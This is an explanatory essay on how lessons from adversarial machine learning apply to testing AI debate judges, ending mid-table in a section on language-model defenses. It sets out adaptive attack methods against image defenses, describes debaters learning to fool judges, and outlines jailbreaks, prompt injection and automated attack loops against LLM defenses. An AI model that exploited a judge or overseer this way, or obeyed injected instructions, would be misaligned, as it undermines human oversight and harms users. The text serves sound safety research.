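# What adaptive attacks on machine-learning defenses teach about testing debate judges

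## What is a debate judge, and what is an adaptive attack?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot easily check the answers. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines each system's training reward.

Debate training depends heavily on the judge because it teaches the systems to make whatever arguments win. If slick falsehoods win, training makes the systems better at producing them, just as efficiently as it would make the systems more honest if honest arguments won. Anyone who wants to rely on debate therefore has to find out how easily a debater can fool the judge.

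The neighbouring field of adversarial machine learning has long experience with that sort of question. It studies how people make machine-learning systems fail with carefully chosen inputs, and how to stop them. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace its first papers to work on spam filters in 2004. The field's record on testing is poor. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be wrong.

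### The debate game

Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. A person rates what the system produces, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works when the person can tell good behaviour from bad. For example, people can easily recognise a robot's backflip, even though it is hard to perform by remote control. On a harder task, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply. That reply might also be flawed, so the exchange continues and becomes a debate.

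In the simplest version, both systems see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then shifts each debater towards whatever wins. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

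Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person who asks where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can now weigh a problem and a solution they hadn't thought of.

The debaters haven't listed every consideration about Alaska and Bali, and under the proposal they don't have to. Training pushes each debater towards its strongest line of argument, so if Alice's best objection fails, the judge has some reason to think her other objections would fail too. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess the moves of two Go professionals can get evidence about which is stronger by watching one game and checking the score.

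All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this is true as an empirical question for each setting, and later theorists have turned it into formal assumptions about the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives up a bias once a debater exposes it may reach better conclusions than the judge could reach alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition.

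Human judges are slow and expensive, and the 2018 proposal already suggested training a model to predict their verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Brown-Cohen and Kenton use a language model as the judge. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob attacks the solution, and the judge decides whether Alice was right. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as the pressure he puts on Alice makes her first answer correct, because they keep only that answer.

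In AI research, "debate" can also mean a group of models discussing a question and taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that method from debate before a judge, which is the only one of the two in which a judge can be fooled.

### Last year's spam

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system make a mistake. In the standard illustration, a small change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case." *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines adversarial examples by the mistake they cause. By that definition, the change need not be invisible, and a misleading argument that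 persuades a debate judge is also an adversarial example.

Spam shows how people find such inputs. A simple filter might add up points for the words in a message and block anything that scores above 3. "Prize" counts for 4 points, "free" for 3 and "click" for 1, while "meeting," which is common in legitimate mail, counts for minus 2. A message with the first three words scores 8, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "prize" so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score falls to 4. Adding "meeting" lowers it to 2, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact.

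In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this for a common type of filter. Their spammer looks for the changes that get a message under the threshold with the least loss to the spammer, and gives up only if that loss is greater than the value of getting through. For example, changes that leave a message too garbled to sell anything make it useless to the spammer.

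Now suppose the filter's makers test it on last year's spam and it blocks 99 percent. This is a static attack, meaning one fixed in advance without regard to the defense under test, since the people who wrote those messages had never seen this filter. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defense. For example, a spammer with access to this filter tries variations of a message and keeps what works. Because spammers can adapt, the result on old spam gives little idea of how the filter will do next month.

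Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary drift in the language of e-mail, which engineers can keep up with by retraining a filter. Methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not *in response to the filter*. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with noise.

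A debater in training is in much the same position as the spammer. Training shifts it towards whatever won with this judge, even if the debater has no malice. Irving and Askell point out that once a human judge is fixed, the debaters that matter are not a random sample, because they will have learned either to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Judge hacking is when a debater wins approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right. A judge's score on old debates is therefore about as trustworthy as the filter's score on old spam. Unlike the spam filter, a debate judge also hears from an opponent with every incentive to expose the trick, and the judge's reliability depends a good deal on how much that opponent helps.

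### What the attacker may do, and for how long

No defense survives an attacker who may do anything, including rewrite the filter's code. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For a debate judge, the attacker wants the judge to pick a wrong answer. It may know everything about the judge, including the internal workings of a judge model (white-box access), or it may see only verdicts. The rules of the debate determine what it may do, for example by setting how long a statement can be and whether the judge can check quotations.

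Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to write down the threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Stating the rules also makes clear which attacks count, since an attack that breaks them doesn't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, an old principle in security, because designs rarely stay secret.

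The attack budget is the number of queries, or the amount of computation, time or human effort, that the attacker may use. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue for a large budget, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how tedious it is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours offers nothing like the security of cryptography. Similarly, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense does not add robustness by slowing an attack from one second to ten.

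Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome it wants. This rate means little unless they also report how many attempts the attacker was allowed. Zero successes in ten attempts is much weaker evidence that a judge is robust than zero in ten million, and a training run that consults the judge on every debate may allow closer to ten million.

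### Right on average, wrong when it counts

A judge's average-case accuracy is how often the judge is right on ordinary cases. Worst-case accuracy is how often the judge is right when someone searches for its mistakes. Let $c(q,a)$ be the chance of a correct verdict on question $q$ when a dishonest debater uses strategy $a$ and the opponent replies. Then

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,[c(q,a)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\min_{a \in A} c(q,a)\Big],$$

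where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $A$ is the set of strategies that the threat model permits. In the average case, $a$ comes from whatever debaters happen to be around. In the worst case, it is the most damaging strategy available for each question. Carlini and colleagues define the robustness of image classifiers in a similar way, using the largest error that a permitted change to each picture can cause.

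A few hundred sampled cases give a decent estimate of average accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is a minimum, so estimating it requires a search for successful attacks. Each one found lowers the measured figure, but when a search fails, a better attacker might still have succeeded. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be lower than the measured one, possibly much lower.

Random testing is especially bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. In practice, the tester cannot tell this system from a perfect one, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it.

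The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers. The first is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy falls faster as the attack grows stronger, until the second is ahead. A developer who picked a debate judge by its score on ordinary questions could likewise choose the one that does worse under a strong attack.

### Debaters that do not exist yet

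Everything so far would also apply to a spam filter, but debate adds a difficulty because it is meant to supervise systems more capable than the judge, including systems that nobody has built yet. Testers can use only the debaters they have. The attacker-strength gap is the difference between those debaters and the stronger ones the judge will later face.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues noted that existing systems were mostly weaker than people at the tasks of interest, so they proposed giving debaters information that the judge could not see, as a substitute for greater reasoning ability. A year later, Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters because no AI system of the time could sustain a debate in ordinary language. They also noted that an experimenter can train the debaters, let them practise and keep only the frequent winners, and still not know whether a better strategy for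 lying exists.

Language models can now debate, so the practical obstacle of 2019 is gone, but the gap remains. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to provide the reward for training the next generation. The judge would then always be a generation behind the model it judges. They also hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless the training process includes something to prevent this. They propose debate as a candidate for that safeguard.

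If Alice and Bob both become stronger debaters, Bob gets better at catching Alice's lies. But the judge still has to follow the exchange, and both debaters may now be far more capable than the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. People can tell when a spam filter fails because junk reaches their inboxes, but they may see no sign that a judge has failed on a question nobody can check independently.

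### Certifying a judge

Certifying a judge would mean making a definite claim about its errors and supporting it well enough for others to rely on it. The closest existing model is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One requirement is that the judge's verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough. Random errors are a minor concern because they should average out over training, but the sketch calls for a bound on systematic errors, which a debater can learn to exploit.

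A certificate would therefore need to bound the share of cases the judge gets wrong on a given kind of question, against debaters of a given strength and budget. All of these conditions matter, and the kind of question is easy to specify wrongly. The natural distribution is the set of questions a judge would meet if nobody chose them to fool it. The induced distribution is the set it meets once debaters have trained to win. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1 percent of natural questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that trained debaters could steer towards a strange set of questions that falls mostly inside that 1 percent. The judge would then be wrong in most actual debates, despite still being 99 percent accurate on natural questions.

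The blank for debaters is even harder to fill. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no permitted attack works, while passing a test shows only that certain attackers failed. Cryptographers meet this demand by defining security against every attacker within a stated limit on computation. A developer of debate can't test every possible debater, so they have to use results from existing debaters to argue about future ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest starting with trial debates in fields like mathematics, where testers know the right answers, but concede that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody knows them. They also leave open how low the error rate would have to be.

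## Why did image-classifier defenses look robust and then fail?

Many image-classifier defenses passed their authors' tests and failed later ones. These defenses are easier to test than a debate judge, since anyone can see that a picture of a horse still shows a horse after small changes to its pixels. Even so, researchers kept overrating their defenses. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defenses and detectors, and their authors' claims held up for only two.

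### Following the gradient

A classifier gives each possible label a score and answers with the highest. To fool it, an attacker first writes down a loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and how fast. The attacker nudges all the pixels accordingly, computes the gradient again and repeats. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the step

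$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj pulls the picture back whenever it strays beyond the permitted change.

Many tests limit how much an attack may change any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. Other tests limit the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the straight-line length of the whole change. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still classifies correctly under attack. Most of the tests use pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks) or ImageNet (larger photographs).

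### Ten detectors

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject these images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first didn't know there was a detector. The second knew everything about it, including its internal parameters. The third knew how the defender had trained the detector but had to develop attacks on a substitute trained with different data.

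Six of the ten did much worse than their authors had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. One detector that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99 percent of adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and also rejected 28 percent of unaltered pictures.

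Other detectors worked against attackers who didn't know about them but failed against attackers who did. One group retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial," and it flagged 98.5 percent of the pictures made by an attacker who didn't know about the retraining. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier. It succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool the original classifier. An attacker who had only a stand-in for the retrained classifier succeeded 98 percent of the time.

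The detectors relied on traces left by particular attacks, and an attacker who knows about a trace can avoid leaving it. One statistical test separated real MNIST digits from adversarial ones very well, but only because the border pixels of MNIST images are nearly always exactly zero and the attack had changed them. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the difference between real and adversarial images disappeared.

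The best of the ten detectors ran each picture through the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network, and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60 percent of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that a fairly good defense had survived an adaptive attack. Instead they worked out that their loss was hard to optimise and replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

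That detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken. Most of the others made the attacker's job no harder or only slightly harder.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

After this, researchers routinely tested new defenses against strong attacks that take many gradient steps, and some seemed to resist them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine reported robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none proved it mathematically.

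Seven of the nine defenses depended on gradient masking, which hides the gradient an attack follows but leaves in place the inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design makes it unavoidable. They got past six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. They distinguish three ways of obfuscating a gradient and give a different way around each.

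**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step that has no useful derivative. For example, suppose a classifier rounds a single pixel $x$ to one decimal place and subtracts 0.5, then answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. At $x = 0.62$, the score is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the answer is "cat." The score is still 0.1 at 0.61 and 0.63, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack doesn't change $x$. Moving $x$ by 0.2, to 0.42, gives a score of $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and flips the answer to "dog," but a tester who relied on the gradient attack might conclude that the classifier is robust at 0.62.

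The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the score with the real rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding had a derivative of 1, as it would if the classifier used $x$ itself. From this gradient, the attacker can tell that lowering $x$ lowers the score. In steps of 0.1, the attacker lowers $x$ from 0.62 to 0.52, where the score is 0, and then to 0.42, where it is negative.

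More generally, suppose a defense passes each picture through a cleaning step $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it. Cleaning should leave a picture looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker cleans the current picture $\hat{x}$ and takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version. If some other layer of the network blocks the gradient, the attacker finds a smooth function close to that layer and uses its derivative instead, but keeps the real layer in the forward calculation. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer there too made the attack much weaker or useless. With the one-pixel classifier, for example, an attacker who also ignored the rounding in the forward calculation might stop at 0.49, where $x - 0.5$ is negative, but the real classifier would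 round 0.49 up to 0.5 and give a score of zero.

One of the nine defenses worked much like this rounding. It replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left it with 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA reduced that to zero.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they run. If the defense randomly shifts or resizes the picture first, a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. For example, four runs might give slopes of 3, −2, 2 and 1 for the same pixel. An attacker who saw only the second would move the pixel the wrong way, but the average of the four is 1, which points the right way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies this averaging at every step. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a set $T$, then

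$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

One team defended ImageNet classifiers by randomly resizing each picture and adding a random border. The team's strongest attack on its own defense used a small, fixed set of these random choices and reduced accuracy to 32.8 percent. The team dismissed an attack over many more choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

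**Exploding and vanishing gradients** arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations, because calculating the gradient means multiplying together the effects of all the steps. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, less than a quadrillionth of it is left at the end, and if each step makes it 1.5 times larger, it grows more than 600-million-fold. A gradient that small or that large is not much use to an attacker. Two of the 2018 defenses had long chains because they used a model of what normal pictures look like to "purify" each input step by step.

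The remedy is reparameterization. The attacker searches over a new variable $z$ instead of over pictures $x$, and builds each picture as $x = h(z)$, with $h$ chosen so that purification leaves the picture unchanged, that is, $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$ and can skip the long chain of computation in $g$. One of the two defenses, Defense-GAN, replaced each digit with the nearest one that an image generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched among the generator's outputs and found digits that fooled the classifier every time.

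This attack would have defeated a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the real one often altered the digit images slightly, which spoiled it. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA and succeeded 45 percent of the time, their one partial success. Defense-GAN's imperfection made it harder to attack, but that doesn't seem like a reason to trust it.

### Testing with the wrong adaptive attack

Researchers responded by attacking their own defenses adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defense papers with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Most of the thirteen papers included attacks that their authors described as adaptive, but three had none.

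All thirteen defenses did substantially worse under new attacks than in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results. Six of the defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10, suggest what went wrong.

| Defense | Robust accuracy in the original tests | Robust accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the original attack |
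|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | It relied on gradients that the defense deliberately destroys |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Repeated logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable |
| Ensemble diversity (smaller permitted change, 0.01) | 48% | 0% | It stopped after ten steps |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | It averaged the results of failed attacks and not the gradients |
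| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | It did not average over the defense's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Its loss rewarded changes that did not help the attacker |

Some of these attacks had stopped too early. The ensemble-diversity defense trains several classifiers to disagree in their lower-ranked guesses. Its developers had tested it with several attacks, but three were nearly identical and took only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense without needing a new idea about it. Making the steps three times larger cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20 percent, and 250 steps to 10 percent. Running the attack three times on each picture brought it down to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack fooled the ensemble on the rest.

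The asymmetrical-training case is more worrying because the defense's developers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. The defense pairs a classifier with ten detectors, one for each label. If the classifier answers "dog," the dog detector decides whether to accept the picture. The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the scores of all nine detectors for the wrong labels. Only one of those detectors matters for any given picture, so the attack wasted most of the permitted change to the picture on the other eight. Tramèr and colleagues did much more damage with a simpler attack that picked one wrong label at a time and raised only that label's detector score.

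The same flaw can appear without obfuscation. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if a higher value does not always mean a stronger attack. Even a perfect search can then fail because it maximizes the wrong quantity. Someone testing a debate judge would make a similar mistake by training a debater to sound confident if confidence only sometimes sways the verdict. The debater might learn to sound extremely confident and still lose, which would make the judge look more robust than it is.

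Another defense failed much as the 2017 detectors had. It added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the classifier's scores shifted in a suspicious way. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that are misclassified either by a narrow margin or with extremely high confidence, and this test could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the classifier got every attacked picture wrong and the detector rejected none of them.

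Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools to break the defenses, so they conclude that the problem was how the defenses had been tested. Defense designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how their own defense differed. An adaptive attack reused this way is static, because it isn't adapted to the new defense. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone can always build a weak defense that stops any one attack, so stopping a reused attack proves little.

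Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the thirteen ideas might help, and ME-Net's training did leave the underlying classifier with a little real robustness. But developers of debate have good reason to be suspicious of an adaptive test that the judge's own designers devised. These defenses failed even though their designers were competent, had passed review at the best conferences, and had usually tried to break their own work.

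### A standard attack

If authors can't be relied on to attack their own defenses well, one remedy is to test every defense with the same strong attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their own step size when progress stalls. A defense can multiply all its scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers but can reduce the ordinary gradient to zero, so one of these versions uses a loss that the scaling doesn't affect. The third is another white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, sends up to 5,000 queries per picture and uses no gradient, so gradient masking does not stop it.

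Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percent. They recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, which seems right because it covered four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where their hand-made attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defenses that reject suspicious pictures. Tramèr and colleagues say that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

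Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, to compare defenses under the same conditions. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that researchers don't simply design defenses to withstand AutoAttack. In 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* still described AutoAttack as the attack most widely considered reliable.

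*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the benchmark's default setting changes pictures so much that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack's realism, but it is weak evidence for the detectors, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid them. Carlini and Wagner exposed the same weakness in earlier tests of detectors in 2017.

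### What adversarial training achieved

The two defenses left standing in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, which means attacking the classifier during training and teaching it the right answers on the resulting pictures. In symbols, it chooses the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

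The inner part searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to reduce the damage. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate the answer. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the main version of this defense. Their attacks fooled it on many pictures, but it kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claims. The other surviving defense kept only 15 percent accuracy under a smaller permitted change.

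Defenses have improved slowly since then. A 2019 model distributed by RobustBench has 59.53 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at the usual limit of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record to 73.71 percent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by training a larger model on hundreds of millions of artificial images. That model classified 93.68 percent of unattacked images correctly. In 2026, *VanillaBench* compared robust models on the same task and found robust accuracies of 27 to 64 percent, with accuracies of 82 to 94 percent on unattacked images. Ordinary classifiers get almost all unattacked images right, so robust models are still less accurate when there is no attack.

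These results all concern tiny pictures with ten possible labels. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their training runs that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 percent, however much computing power developers use. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

People would also fall short of 100 percent on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 adversarial pictures that had fooled their best model to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. They classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of something else. If people got every remaining picture right, they would average about 90 percent. This was a very small study, but it shows that a threat model can permit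 changes that alter the correct answer, and a test that ignores this will wrongly count some of the classifier's answers as mistakes.

Adversarial training also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. The 2018 defense that turned pixels into ones and zeros seemed to reach 80 percent accuracy when combined with adversarial training. Under BPDA it fell to 30 percent, which was worse than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training couldn't find the defense's real weaknesses, so the training didn't make it resistant to them. The same thing happened to k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net. It could easily happen to a debate judge too, if developers train it against debaters that aren't skilled enough to find its worst errors.

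Even when a model is trained against a strong attack, its robustness covers only certain kinds of changes to an image. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes with a limit on how much each pixel can vary gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still listed this as a weakness of adversarial training, along with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and poor scaling to large models.

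### A guarantee inside a ball

Adversarial training has survived many attacks, but no one has proved that a better attack won't break it. Some defenses come with a proof. The best known is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee of its kind.

The method turns any classifier into a smoothed one. To label a picture, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, asks the original classifier about every copy and returns the most common answer. A small adversarial change gets lost in the much larger noise. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer then cannot change as long as the attacker's change is shorter, in $\ell_2$ distance, than the certified radius

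$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "horse" and the other 10 percent "deer," then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$. The radius is therefore $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. No change shorter than that can turn the smoothed answer into "deer," whatever method the attacker uses.

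To prove this, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that says "horse" for at least 90 percent of the noisy copies, and asked which of them an attacker could damage most. The worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this classifier, a change of length 0.5 leaves "horse" with about 61 percent of the noisy copies, and its share drops to half only at 0.64. Every other classifier they considered does at least as well. The proof needs no assumptions about how the network works, and it holds however clever the attacker is.

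In practice, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. If the top answer isn't clearly more common than the rest, the method abstains.

Certified defenses are considerably less accurate. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12 percent at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows a change of a single pixel from black to white, or of a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

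The guarantee covers only changes inside the ball, which for the horse picture means changes shorter than 0.64. Moving every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, which most people would hardly notice, is a change of about 1.74, so it isn't covered. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be any larger without further assumptions, because for every change beyond it, some classifier with the same percentages would give a different answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" on certifiable defenses. A certificate establishes only that the answer stays the same throughout the ball, so a smoothed classifier that mistakes a horse for a deer can have a certificate for "deer."

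## Did defenses for language models repeat the mistake?

Defenses for language models mostly repeated the mistake. The lessons from image classifiers were years old when researchers began defending language models, yet they tested many of the new defenses only against old or weak attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defenses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

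The defenses deal with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's e-mails to a stranger. Prompt injection is especially dangerous when the model is an agent, which means it can act through tools such as an e-mail account or a calendar.

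Many developers tested their defenses on a fixed list of prompts that had fooled earlier models, which is like testing a spam filter on last year's spam. Others ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues think these tests are worse than the ones researchers on adversarial examples were running a decade earlier.

### Propose, score, select, update

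All of Nasr and colleagues' attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to succeeding, selects the best and uses them to update the next round of proposals. The researchers implemented this loop in four ways, and against each defense they used the methods they thought most likely to work.

The gradient version is closest to the image attacks. It estimates which replacement words would make the model more likely to give the forbidden answer, then tries them. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable on text and used it against only one defense.

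The reinforcement-learning version trains a language model as the attacker. The attacker is given the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. It sends a text to the defended system, gets back the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It goes through 32 of these sessions for each task, and training shifts it towards whatever scored well. A debater trained against a judge learns in much the same way.

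The attacker's scores against a defense called Data Sentinel were uniformly low at first. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defense. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that Data Sentinel was secure.

In the search version, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of good attempts to build on and stops after at most 800 queries. Gradient masking doesn't stop this attack or the one that uses reinforcement learning, just as it didn't stop Square Attack.

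For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can learn from it. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They typed in an attack, watched what the agent did and revised the attack. They did not know whether a defense was running.

### Twelve defenses

| Type | Defense | How it is supposed to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
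|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | above 95% |
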